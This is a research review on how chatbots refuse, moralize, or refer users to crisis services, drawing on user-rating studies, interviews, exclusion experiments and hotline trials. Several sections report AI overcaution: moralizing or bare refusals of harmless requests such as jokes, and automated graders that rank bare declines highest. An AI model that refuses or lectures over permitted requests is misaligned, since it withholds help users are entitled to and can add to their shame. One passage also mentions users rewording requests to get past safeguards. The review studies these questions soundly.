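| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 11% | 52% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 33% | 27% |
| Criticism that slips out | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 22% | 40% |

The polite chatbot did best on every measure in the table. Some people who got orders wanted to do the opposite. One felt like watching television "just to spite the algorithm," even though they knew its advice was right. On average, though, even the direct version hardly made people angry, since its anger rating of 2.45 is well toward the "disagree" end of the scale.

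The direct chatbot was bossy but didn't blame anyone, so it only partly resembles a moralizing refusal. The slips are a closer match because they contain disapproval. They made people feel guiltier than the polite messages did (2.53 versus 2.10) but persuaded fewer people. One participant felt shamed and expected to be too upset to eat. Others liked being "called out" and compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend.

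Participants in this experiment imagined the whole situation, including their intention to change. None of them was drunk, frightened or dependent on a drug, and the chatbot never refused a request. Someone who asks a real question and gets a reproach instead of an answer may react more strongly than a paid volunteer reading a scenario about hamburgers. The experiment can't show how much stronger that reaction would be, or whether it would still matter the next day.

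### Stigma

An angry user may carry on out of defiance. An ashamed one may carry on in secret, which is harder for anyone to notice.

*What is the impact of mental health-related stigma on help-seeking?* (Clement et al., 2015) reviewed 144 studies with about 90,000 participants. People who felt more stigma were somewhat less likely to seek help, with a median association of *d* = −0.27. As a rough guide, if half of the people who feel little stigma would seek help, a shift of that size would lower the figure to about 39% among people who feel more. Shame about oneself and shame about getting treatment were the kinds of stigma most often linked to not seeking help. Among the barriers related to stigma, people most often reported worrying about who would find out.

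This finding makes judgment from a chatbot look riskier than the modest effects of reactance suggest. Someone who fears disclosure may tell a chatbot first because nobody will find out. If the reply is disapproving, they may reasonably expect a doctor or a parent to judge them more harshly. In Li and colleagues' audit, about 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm criticized the request, which suggests that disapproving replies are not rare.

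Most of the research on stigma, however, is observational, and severe depression can cause both shame and a reluctance to call anyone, so a link between the two doesn't show that shame stops people from seeking help. Stigma also builds up over years, from families, newspapers and workplaces, and a single sentence from a chatbot may add almost nothing to it. The experiment with Canadian offenders provides some of the closest experimental evidence that judgment does most harm to people who already feel worthless, but the offenders with low self-esteem were exposed to it for eight weeks. A user who talks to a chatbot every night might eventually be exposed to a comparable amount.

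### The case for judgment

People maintain norms partly by expressing disapproval. If a friend announces that he is going to drive home drunk, most people would think it odd, even wrong, to respond with perfect neutrality. If a chatbot used by a billion people never disapproved of anything, it might gradually make dangerous or cruel behavior seem normal. This is a reasonable worry, and an experiment with single conversations would miss an effect that took years to appear.

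Disapproval usually works because the person receiving it cares what the person giving it thinks, or because other people are watching. Both conditions are mostly absent from a private conversation with a machine, though some users may still care what it thinks. One of Cox and colleagues' participants wrote, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it."

People can also learn what the norm is without being reproached. White and Miller cite research in which heavy drinkers drank less after receiving a letter that compared their drinking with other people's, even though they never met a counselor. They learned from the letter that their drinking was unusual and could decide for themselves what to think about it.

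Some people respond well to firmness. In psychotherapy research, directive therapists have tended to get better results with patients who rarely resist direction and worse results with patients who often resist it. In Cox and colleagues' study, several participants found the polite chatbot bland, and one had expected it to say how bad it was to look at a screen before bed. But a therapist can be directive without being judgmental, by setting the agenda and giving clear instructions while treating the patient with respect.

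The case for judgment is strongest when the user intends to hurt someone else. If a man asks for help blackmailing a former partner, his feelings are not the main concern, and a chatbot shouldn't treat the request as a matter of taste. Still, withholding the help provides most of the protection. It is unclear whether condemnation adds anything, though it might stop someone who is acting on impulse and hasn't quite admitted to himself what he is doing. Making the drunk drivers ashamed did not make them safer, and they are the closest tested case because they too had endangered other people.

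The chatbot also has to be right about the user's intention. Someone who asks how to locate a phone may be stalking a partner, or may suspect that a partner is stalking them. An accusation would probably achieve little with the stalker, and it could end the one conversation in which the victim was looking for help. The chatbot can refuse to locate the phone without insulting either person by saying, "I can't help locate another person's phone, but I can help you check whether someone is tracking yours."

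### A warning without blame

Warnings have a much better record than reproaches. *Appealing to fear* (2015), a large meta-analysis of messages that try to frighten people into safer behavior, found a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior (*d* = 0.29) and identified no circumstances in which such messages backfired. The messages worked better when they presented the danger as serious and likely to affect the reader, told people what they could effectively do about it, and recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one.

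Research on reactance fits with this. Messages about what people stand to lose provoked no more reactance than messages about what they stand to gain (*r* = −.02), though that figure comes from only 12 comparisons. People seem to object less to hearing about a danger than to being ordered around. The counseling evidence is less encouraging, because Patterson and Forgatch's clients resisted teaching as well as confrontation. But those clients may not have asked to be taught, whereas someone who types a question has usually asked for the information.

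An invented example shows how the two can be separated. Someone writes that they have had four pints and asks how to sober up fast enough to drive home. A moralizing refusal might read:

> "Drunk driving is selfish and shows a complete disregard for other people's lives. I won't help you do something so irresponsible."

The same warning without the blame might read:

> "Please don't drive tonight. Coffee, food and cold showers won't sober you up. Only time will, and four pints can still affect you in the morning. You could kill yourself or someone else on the way home. Is there anyone who could pick you up, or would you like help finding a taxi?"

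The second reply is, if anything, more frightening than the first. It still warns about the danger to other people but doesn't judge the driver's character. It also corrects the belief that coffee helps, a mistake that could get someone killed and that the first reply leaves uncorrected. And it recommends something the person can do once, tonight, which is the kind of advice that worked best in the research on fear.

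"Please don't drive" is still an instruction, and Cox and colleagues' results suggest it will irritate some people. They would probably prefer "Have you considered a taxi?", but a suggestion that gentle could leave a drunk reader thinking that driving was a reasonable second choice. When the danger is immediate, being clear matters more than avoiding some irritation.

This approach depends on the person wanting to avoid the danger. Learning that something could be lethal does not deter someone who is thinking about suicide, and a more frightening warning may make matters worse. A reply to that person should also avoid blame, but it needs something other than a vivid description of the risk.

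## What does a bare decline do to the user?

A bare decline, such as a chatbot replying "I can't help with that", doesn't reproach the user, but it also gives them almost no information. It doesn't tell a drunk person, for example, that coffee won't sober them up. People clearly dislike such replies, but researchers have barely begun to study whether the replies do them any lasting harm.

### How people rate it

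Wester and colleagues ran two studies, one on requests that a model was unable to fulfill and one on requests that its policies prohibited. Participants found the bare decline the most frustrating and rated it less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other denials. They generally liked the diverting style.

Zheng and colleagues chose requests that could be innocent or harmful depending on the motive, covering offensive language, dangerous or sensitive subjects, false information and privacy. Each of the 480 participants rated replies to eight requests, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Four of the replies were full answers. The other four were a bare decline, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to related information and a partial answer. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and their willingness to use the chatbot again.

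The bare decline lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction the most of the four refusals. The partial answer did best, with less than half the bare decline's negative effect. Explanations and redirections fell in between, with explanations slightly ahead, especially on transparency. But these partial answers were deliberately vague, and nobody's safety depended on the missing detail.

People who vote on chatbots without a researcher's instructions also dislike refusals. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, compares replies from two models and picks a winner or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these contests, each with a single prompt. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the full set. The classifier was about 88% accurate in a test.

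Pasch called a refusal technical if the model lacked some ability or information, and ethical if it declined because of safety, law or propriety. A disclaimer is a reply that expresses a reservation but still attempts the task. The table gives the percentage of contests that each type of reply won, lost and tied.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
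| Normal answer | 36 | 33 | 31 | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 46 | 39 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 51 | 41 | 4 |

Voters voted against ethical refusals far more than technical ones, and the gap remained after Pasch adjusted for the models and the length of their replies. Voters may accept "I don't have today's prices" as a fact about the machine but take an ethical refusal as a judgment about themselves. We can't confirm this from the votes, because nobody asked the voters for their reasons.

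The 8% figure also covers more than bare declines. When someone asked how to hack a computer, Pasch counted "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" as an ethical refusal, so the category mixes one-line replies with lectures. Ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or stayed closer to the subject of the prompt, which suggests that voters liked the one-line replies least. Long refusals are more likely to include a reason or an alternative. But people who compare chatbots tend to favor long replies of any kind, so it isn't clear how much either helped.

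Voters were slightly more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was plainly sensitive. These refusals won 11% of contests when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. The tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and many of the others were requests for jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Pasch gives no separate result for self-harm. Being refused a joke is different from being turned away in a crisis, so these votes are a poor guide to how a suicidal person would react.

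### Why ratings can't settle the question

One of Zheng and colleagues' prompts asked for classic jokes. Participants imagined wanting them either for a light-hearted coffee table book or to turn against a group of people. Participants preferred the full answer in both the harmless and the malicious role, so a high rating doesn't show that a reply was safe to give. The researchers had screened the replies for harmful content, so the result also doesn't prove that people would welcome instructions for a crime.

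Participants playing a malicious user rated refusals lower than participants playing a harmless user did, even though refusing was right only in the malicious case. A developer choosing whom to refuse by ratings alone would therefore refuse the harmless users.

Participants' ethical judgments also varied with the replies. How well a reply matched their expectations explained much more of the variation in their ratings than the motive did, and the style of the reply helped predict what they thought the chatbot should have done. People who got used to bare declines might therefore rate them higher even if the declines remained just as harmful.

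Automated graders are no better a guide. Zheng and colleagues tested six models that score other models' replies, including five of a type developers use in training. They often ranked partial answers last among the refusals, and several ranked the bare decline first when the user's motive was malicious. The researchers think this partly explains why models seldom gave partial answers. These rankings may also have encouraged bare declines in older models such as GPT-4o.

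All the participants in these experiments were also role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in role. A volunteer who only imagines needing an answer has little at stake when refused. The main source on how people react when they do need an answer is Tang and colleagues' study of refusals in conversations about mental health.

### Shame, anger and a lost friend

In one survey, 32 users and 21 mental health professionals rated the psychological effect of refusals in short written scenarios. On a seven-point scale where 4 means neither helpful nor harmful, users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Both averages were close to neutral, but opinions varied widely (standard deviations 1.92 and 1.70), so many people saw clear harm or clear benefit. The two groups combined expected worse effects in the first hours than in the long run.

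The difference between users and professionals may be due to chance. If each person contributed one rating, the margin of error would be about one point either way, more than twice the difference. The groups also judged different material, because users got scenarios that matched how they used chatbots, while professionals got theirs at random. Only 13 of the 32 users had received a refusal themselves while seeking support.

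The scenarios lean toward bad experiences, because people who were helped or unbothered by a refusal had little reason to post about it. Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and the news for words such as "refuse," "deny" and "guardrails." Of the 2,791 results, only 18 described a chatbot refusal in enough detail to use, and the researchers condensed these into seven scenarios. Most of the Reddit posts about being refused concerned human therapists, other healthcare providers or crisis services rather than chatbots.

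The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The interviews show how a short refusal might hurt, though sixteen are too few to show how common a reaction is. The man who later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help had come to think of it as a friend, partly because of newspaper articles and other people's stories. When it would no longer talk to him about something, he felt he "was losing a friend." Another man, who had wanted help during an argument online, felt "kind of betrayed" by the refusal, although he knew he was dealing with a machine with safety rules. He later accepted the reason for it but "still felt like nobody could help" him.

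A woman with a disability said that the first refusals she got from chatbots made her feel ashamed. She gave two examples, "I can't talk about that" and "you're bringing up something inappropriate." The first is a bare decline, but the second blames her, and she didn't distinguish between their effects.

Users may feel blamed by a refusal even when it doesn't blame them. Tang and colleagues found that users often paid less attention to a refusal's wording than to whether it meant they were at fault. When a chatbot gives no reason, users have to guess one, and those who already feel ashamed will probably blame themselves.

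The same woman still preferred hard refusals to soft ones, by which she meant stock phrases inside paragraphs that seem to continue the conversation. She called them "camouflaged" and said they spoil the voice of the thing that is supposed to support her. With a hard refusal, she at least knew that something she had written had set off the system.

Her preference conflicts with Zheng and colleagues' ratings, in which replies with no sign of refusal scored highest. This is probably because their participants saw one vague reply each, whereas she had learned to recognize the stock phrases. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newer users. She is only one person, but if she is right, experiments that show each person a single reply will make vague answers look better than they are for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

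The effect of a refusal probably also depends on what came before it. Tang and colleagues argue that a refusal hurts partly because the product has encouraged people to expect a warm companion. On that view, "I can't help with that" would do little harm to a first-time user and much more to someone who has confided in the app for weeks. Several participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits at the start, and one professional compared this to telling new patients when she would have to break confidentiality.

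### Can an abrupt refusal cause a second injury?

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) similarly hypothesize that a chatbot can harm people by suddenly breaking off an emotional conversation for safety reasons, which they call "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm." The harm is secondary because it comes from the safety measure rather than the trouble the person came with. They suggest that when a person has confided in the chatbot and begun to feel safe, and a safeguard then replaces its warm replies with a script, the person takes this as rejection, feels ashamed or abandoned, and becomes less willing to seek help from people or machines.

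Ni and Yang acknowledge that their proposal has no outcome data. Their main illustration is one anonymous post from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. Otherwise they rely mostly on theories of attachment and on counseling, where a therapist who ends treatment without a transition has abandoned the client and broken professional ethics.

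The comparison with therapists is loose, because a therapist who abandons a client stops treating them, while a chatbot that declines one question will usually answer the next. The hypothesis therefore fits "I can't continue this conversation" better than it fits a bare decline to a single request. It also concerns people who have already formed some bond with the chatbot, but many who ask about drugs or sex only want a fact.

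Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Distressed people write about dangerous things, so chatbots probably refuse them more often. Refused users would then feel worse afterward than other users even if the refusal had no effect. Ni and Yang recognize this problem and call for studies that follow users over time and separate the harm caused by how a chatbot refuses from the vulnerability users already had.

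They also want randomized trials of their proposed alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard. Under this standard, the chatbot would explain its limits early in the conversation. If a risky subject came up, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, say in plain language that a safety rule applies, and offer two to four safe options. It would also make clear that the limit comes from its design and not from anything the person did. Ni founded an organization that works on human–AI interaction in mental health, though the two say that their proposal promotes no product.

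The extra steps in a gentler refusal could prolong dangerous conversations, and Ni and Yang want the trials to check whether they do. If a chatbot takes ten kind messages to say no, each one gives the person another chance to reword the request and get past the safeguard.

Developers have enough users to run such a trial. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit or implicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1 million of OpenAI's 700 million weekly users in July 2025. If 10% of people contacted someone for help within a week of a bare decline, and 12% did so after a decline that gave a reason without blame, researchers would need about 3,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting consent and following up would be much harder than finding enough people. Still, developers already choose a wording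 for all these users without knowing which is better.

### What exclusion by a computer does

Until someone runs that trial, the closest experiments are on social exclusion, and many of them use a game called Cyberball. A participant plays catch on a screen with two or more computer-controlled players. In one version, everyone gets the ball equally often. In the other, the participant gets a couple of throws at the start and then none, while the others keep playing. Nobody explains why, so the game resembles a bare decline more closely than experiments in which people learn why they were rejected.

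*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball experiments that had a total of 11,869 participants. The average effect was very large (*d* above 1.4). If the scores follow a normal curve, about 92% of excluded players did worse than the average included player. Most measures concerned how people felt, such as their mood or their sense of belonging, self-esteem and control. Others concerned how they treated people afterward, such as how much they gave to charity.

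The effect doesn't depend on believing that the other players are human. In *How low can you go* (Zadro, Williams and Richardson, 2004), participants who were told they were playing against a computer found exclusion about as unpleasant as those who believed they were playing with people. In a second study, exclusion hurt about as much even when participants were told that the other players were only following a script. Excluded players also felt angry, according to the account of this research in *Mobile Health Interventions*. Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder (2022), in *Social pain by non-social agents*, found that people will even punish a computer for excluding them.

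These results are good evidence that people can feel rejected by software. They also complicate Ni and Yang's explanation. The players had never confided in the computer, so people evidently don't need a bond with a machine to feel hurt by it. A bond might make the hurt worse, as Ni and Yang expect, but Cyberball can't show whether it does.

Cyberball also differs from a refusal in that excluded players watch the others carry on without them, whereas a refused user gets a reply and can ask something else. Researchers compare excluded players with fully included ones, which is like comparing a bare decline with a full answer. The more useful comparison is between a bare decline and another way of saying no. The very large effect in Cyberball is therefore weak evidence about how much a reason or a kind word would help.

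The experiments also don't show lasting harm. Hartgerink and colleagues found no sign that the effect shrank as time passed after the game, but the final measurements came at the end of the same study. They note that it would be unethical to exclude people for months to test for longer effects. The hurt may also be partly a reflex. *Facing ostracism* describes how players feel excluded even when catching the ball costs them money, and even when they believe the others belong to the Ku Klux Klan. People who feel bad about missing a game they had good reason to avoid may well recover the same day.

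An experiment with a robot suggests that the effect of being left out depends partly on how the person interprets it. In *Beyond Attention* (2025), participants whom a robot left out tended to feel excluded, and that feeling helped explain why their psychological needs were less satisfied. But being left out did not automatically worsen their mood. If refusals work similarly, they do more harm when the user takes them as rejection, and explaining the reason in one sentence could make that less likely.

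### The case for a bare decline

After a bare decline, the user knows at once that the chatbot won't answer, whereas they can mistake a vague reply for a complete answer. They can then look elsewhere, which may help or harm them. The woman who preferred hard refusals valued their clarity, even though she had found them painful.

A bare decline also leaves little room for criticism. Explained refusals scored higher than bare ones in Zheng and colleagues' ratings, but newer models' explanations are mostly ethical and often critical. In Li and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o's replies almost never contained criticism. Someone who already feels worthless might well be better off with GPT-4o's single sentence than with a paragraph about why their request is wrong. The short reply also contains no instructions, so it is less likely to provoke reactance than a reply full of them.

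Above all, a bare decline gives the user no dangerous detail. If someone asks how to end their life, a partial answer may include general facts that seem safe to mention but aren't, and a one-sentence refusal avoids that risk. Brevity also helps when someone keeps rewording a request to get a different answer, because a long explanation may show them which part to change.

Stopping a conversation can also help the user. The man who had felt he was losing a friend said that when ChatGPT shut him down, he realized he was getting "too worked up" and began to feel better. If a chatbot has spent an hour agreeing with someone's dark thoughts, stopping may do more good than continuing gently.

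These are good reasons to refuse clearly and briefly, but they aren't reasons to say nothing else. A chatbot could reply to a request for a suicide method with:

> "I won't give information about ways to die. You haven't done anything wrong by telling me this, and you can keep talking to me about what's happening."

This invented reply is as clear as a bare decline and reveals no more information. It also rules out the explanation for the refusal that an ashamed person is most likely to assume. However, it keeps the conversation open, which carries the risk that Ni and Yang want to test, and nobody has shown that it would lead more people to get help.

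A bare decline is hardest to defend when it withholds information that would protect the user, as with the drinker who can't sleep and asks about a sedative. That person may not feel hurt, and may rate the reply as merely unhelpful, but still hasn't been warned about combining the sedative with alcohol.

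## Does a referral get people to help?

A referral gives the user somewhere to go, which a bare refusal doesn't. But no trial appears to have measured how many people who get a crisis number from a chatbot go on to use it. The closest evidence comes from scripted programs that showed crisis services to people in distress online. Their designers tried to improve on a plain list of numbers with barrier reduction, in which the program asks why a person would not use a service and responds to that reason.

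### Trials of a better referral

Koko ran an online network where people posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see those situations differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 1,580 users whose posts Koko's software or moderators had flagged for a risk of serious physical harm. Koko collected no personal details, but the average age of users in a separate survey was 18. Koko had randomly assigned the 1,580 users to one of two versions of the app when they joined. Both versions showed them a list of crisis services, and the control version showed only the list.

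In the other version, a bot asked after the list, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 22% answered "very likely." The bot showed the others a menu of common reasons for avoiding crisis services, each of which they could tap to read a short reply. About half (53%) chose "I just want to chat," 43% didn't want the police called, and 31% felt that their thoughts were too intense. In its replies, the bot treated each worry as reasonable before correcting any mistake behind it.

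Typically about 11 hours later, the bot asked whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the barrier-reduction group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That difference of 9.1 percentage points means about one more person would try a service for every 11 who received the barrier-reduction routine (1 ÷ 0.091).

However, only 41% of the users replied. If none of the others used a service, the rates were 20.5% in the barrier-reduction group and 16.1% in the control group, and the bot would have to reach about 23 people for one more to use a service. The difference would disappear if, for example, 20% of the users who didn't reply in the control group had used a service but only 13% of those in the barrier-reduction group had. Jaroszewski and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically and got nearly the same result as before, but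 such estimates assume that users who didn't reply behaved like similar users who did.

The yes answers are also hard to interpret. The bot had spent longer encouraging one group to try the services, so people in that group may have felt more pressure to say they had. For about two in five people who said yes, the researchers don't know which service they meant. Of those who had told the bot they were not in a crisis, 41% later said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect some of these users had wrongly denied being in a crisis. But some may have counted opening a link as trying a service.

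Many social media platforms show a hotline number when someone searches for or posts a word such as "suicide." *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) points out that little research has examined whether young people use hotlines offered this way. It reports a randomized test of a single-session intervention built into social media. Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, co-wrote both this study and the Koko trial, which makes an independent test more valuable.

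The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 70% of the people who take it score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues at the helpline (2024) recruited 1,222 visitors with severe scores, excluding those who already said they were likely to get in touch. They asked everyone why they might not want to talk to a counselor. The control group then read general advice, while the barrier-reduction group read a message that matched their reason, with quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help.

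At the end, everyone could press "exit" or "helpline." In the barrier-reduction group, 33.1% chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is from about 9 points worse to 4 points better, so a benefit as large as Koko's is unlikely here. More people also quit the barrier-reduction version before the end (40% versus 34%), perhaps because it gave them more to read.

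The tailored messages did raise people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later, which averaged 2.78 on a five-point scale compared with 2.55 in the control group. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether anyone contacted it.

### Why the results differ

Being asked about their reasons may help people more than the reply they get. Koko's bot asked only the barrier-reduction group about their intentions and reasons, whereas the Dutch trial asked both groups for their reasons. If being asked is what helps, the Koko trial would show a difference between groups and the Dutch trial would not. In the Koko trial, users who explored more of the bot's replies were also no more likely to use a service, which is consistent with this explanation.

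About a third of each Dutch group chose the helpline, far more than the usual share of test-takers who reach its contact page. This is also weak evidence that asking about barriers increases the use of referrals. The figure may instead be high because the participants had volunteered for a study and faced a choice between two buttons. A trial could settle this by adding a third group that gets the list without the question.

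The trials also measured different things. Koko's bot asked users hours later whether they had used any of several services, so a teenager who waited until her parents were asleep to text one would count. The Dutch trial counted only an immediate click on one link. Clicks are harder to exaggerate than answers from memory, but they don't show that someone talked to a counselor.

Whether a referral works may also depend on why people avoid help. Koko's designers chose to address barriers that they could correct with a fact or two, such as the belief that calling a hotline always brings the police. They left out the belief that one is not in real danger, because the bot could not know whether that belief was mistaken and might have seemed dismissive. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for not seeking help was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough." People who completed the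 trial scored about 33 out of 50 on a scale where 21 counts as severe. A paragraph and some quotes probably won't change the mind of someone who feels undeserving of help.

Finally, the difference may be partly due to chance. The confidence interval for the Koko result runs from about 1.5 to 17 points, so a true benefit of 2 to 4 points would be compatible with both trials. Even that would be worth having, because the message costs almost nothing to send, but most people who ignore a plain crisis number would also ignore a carefully written referral.

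### People who have already tried the hotline

A later American study, *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024), adapted the Koko approach for adults who had been suicidal for a long time. The researchers sent 74 people with recent suicidal thoughts several short surveys a day for two weeks. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, a scripted program called ResourceBot offered crisis services, asked what might stop the person from using them, and responded to the answer, at most once a day.

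Thirty-six people received ResourceBot a total of 221 times, and they opened and answered it 87% of the time. An hour after each answer, the researchers asked whether the person had used a crisis service. They got 165 replies, none of which reported using one. The most common explanations were that the service wouldn't help (46%) and that the person had handled it alone (42%).

At the start, 49 of the 74 said that crisis lines would not help them. The 25 who had called one before rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average. A program can correct a false belief about the police, but it can't easily dispel doubts that come from a person's own disappointing call.

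The study had no control group, so it can't show whether ResourceBot was any worse than a plain list. Only 35 people ever answered it. Even if 8% of such people would use a service after these prompts, about one in twenty groups of that size would include nobody who used one. The threshold was also low, and somebody who rates their intent at 2 out of 10 may not need a crisis line that evening. But people who reported high intent were about as unwilling as those who reported low intent.

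ResourceBot's results also show why clicks can be a misleading measure of whether people get help. The app had a permanent list of crisis services, and participants clicked on a service 199 times to read about it. In the daily surveys, only three people reported using any kind of crisis help during the two weeks, and one of them reported calling a crisis line.

ResourceBot users chose texting 81 times and calling 19 times when asked how they would prefer to make contact. Someone who has just typed a confession into a chatbot may well prefer texting too, so a referral that gives only a number to call may leave out the option they are most likely to consider.

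These studies offer little support for some researchers' expectation that people become less willing to seek help as their suicidal thoughts become more severe, a tendency known as help negation. Risk level didn't predict stated willingness on Koko, and severity didn't predict who pressed the Dutch helpline button. But almost everyone in the Dutch trial was severely suicidal, so the trial could easily have missed a difference between them and people with milder thoughts.

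### How many people a trial would need

Even if barrier reduction does lead more people to crisis services, that leaves open whether fewer of them attempt suicide. Like a trial of deaths, a trial of attempts would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

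*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The formula squares the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people. The table applies it to the Koko result and to two invented results for suicide attempts.

| Outcome | Without the better referral | With it | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says they used a crisis service | 39.8% | 48.9% | 460 |
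| Attempts suicide | 1.0% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Attempts suicide | 1.0% | 0.91% | 180,000 |

About 325 people per group answered the Koko trial's follow-up. That was somewhat too few to measure even the trial's own outcome reliably, so the reported effect may be too large.

Even a fall from 1.0% to 0.8% may be too hopeful. If barrier reduction sent an extra 9 in 100 people to a crisis service, as in the Koko trial, and those people were at average risk, the overall rate would fall only to 0.91% even if the service prevented every attempt among them. A larger fall would require barrier reduction to reach people at unusually high risk or to help in some way other than through the service.

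Koko took about six weeks to find its 1,580 users. At that rate, it would need about five years to find 70,000 users, or about twelve years to get 70,000 follow-up answers if only 41% of users responded. About a million potentially suicidal people use ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI could find enough people in days.

### From the crisis line to treatment

Crisis line counselors refer many of the people who reach them to yet another service. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviews 33 studies. In one, researchers phoned 654 people about two weeks after a counselor at the American Lifeline had referred them to health care, and 42% had followed through. In another, 33% of callers referred to a mental health service had made or kept an appointment.

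Callers who were already in treatment were about three times as likely to use a mental health referral as those who were not (77% versus 26%). Callers with insurance were also more likely to use one than those without (60% versus 36%). Much of the apparent success of these referrals therefore comes from people returning to care they already had. Chatbot users who have no therapist, and may have turned to a chatbot for that reason, are the least likely to get care through a referral.

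Few people might get from a first referral to further care. Among the Koko users who replied, about 40 out of 100 said they had used a service after seeing the plain list. If 42% of them followed an onward referral, about 17 of the original 100 would reach further care. If none of the users who didn't reply had used a service, the figure would be about 7 in 100. This is only a rough estimate, because the two percentages come from different groups and not every caller needs further care.

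American veterans are much more likely to get care after a referral. Medical records show that 91% of callers to the Veterans Crisis Line who had used the veterans' health system before came in for care within a week of a referral, as did 71% of those who hadn't. The health system runs both the hotline and the clinics, and hotline counselors can refer callers to a suicide prevention coordinator. A referral probably works better when someone is expecting the person. However, the analysis covered only 64% of eligible referrals, and the rest may have led to care less often.

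### What crisis lines achieve

A call may help even if it leads to no further care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, 16 of them about crisis support by phone or text. People consistently felt less distressed or less suicidal after talking to a counselor. In the largest study of text chats, two-thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal by the end. Results were worse in a moderated forum where suicidal people talked to one another. There, 35% felt better, 12% felt worse, and about one in eight had come to look for suicide methods.

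Most of these studies had no comparison group. People call when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later without having spoken to anyone. Hoffberg and colleagues rated about 80% of the studies in their review at high risk of bias, often because researchers had left out the callers in greatest danger or lost touch with most of the others. They found only two randomized trials, and neither compared calling with not calling.

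In the better of the two trials, researchers listened in on 1,507 Lifeline calls and found that callers were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end if the counselor had completed a workshop on suicide intervention. So the quality of the call matters. In an earlier study of 1,431 American calls in 2003 and 2004, counselors never asked half of the callers about suicidal thoughts, and 16% of the calls fell below minimum standards. Standards may have improved since then, but people who had a bad call twenty years ago may still be unwilling to try again because of it.

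The most encouraging evidence on deaths comes from the launch of 988, which replaced the Lifeline's old number in July 2022. According to HealthDay's *Launch of 988 lifeline tied to drop in suicides in teens* (2026), Patel and colleagues used American death records since 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without 988. AJMC (2026) reports that there had been 35,529 suicides by the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below it in the states where calls rose least.

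The comparison between states is better evidence than the national total, because the projection could have been too high. But deaths were also well below the projection in the states that used 988 least, so something other than the extra calls probably explains much of the national fall. States that expanded their hotlines may also have improved other services. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) calls the findings "strong early evidence" but notes that they do not show causality. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicide deaths across all ages rose by nearly 250 in 2025, even though contacts to 988 kept growing.

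Many people who might benefit from 988 do not use it. Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use it. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* describes an earlier national survey, from mid-2023, in which 6% of adults in serious psychological distress had used 988 for themselves and only 47% had heard of it. A chatbot's referral was useful news to those who had not, but it becomes less useful each time the chatbot repeats it.

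### The fear of police

Many people avoid crisis lines because they think the counselor will send the police. In the Koko trial, 43% of those who were not "very likely" to use the services gave this as a reason. A smaller share of the older participants in the ResourceBot study mentioned it (17 of 74).

Koko's bot told worried users that such interventions happened in fewer than 1% of cases. In a study described by Hoffberg and colleagues, counselors judged the caller to be at imminent risk in 491 Lifeline calls from 2012, and about a quarter of those calls ended with emergency services going to the caller without the caller's cooperation. The two figures are compatible because the second covers only callers judged to be at imminent risk. If 2 in 100 calls came from people at imminent risk, for example, and a quarter of those led to an unwanted visit, that would be 0.5% of all calls.

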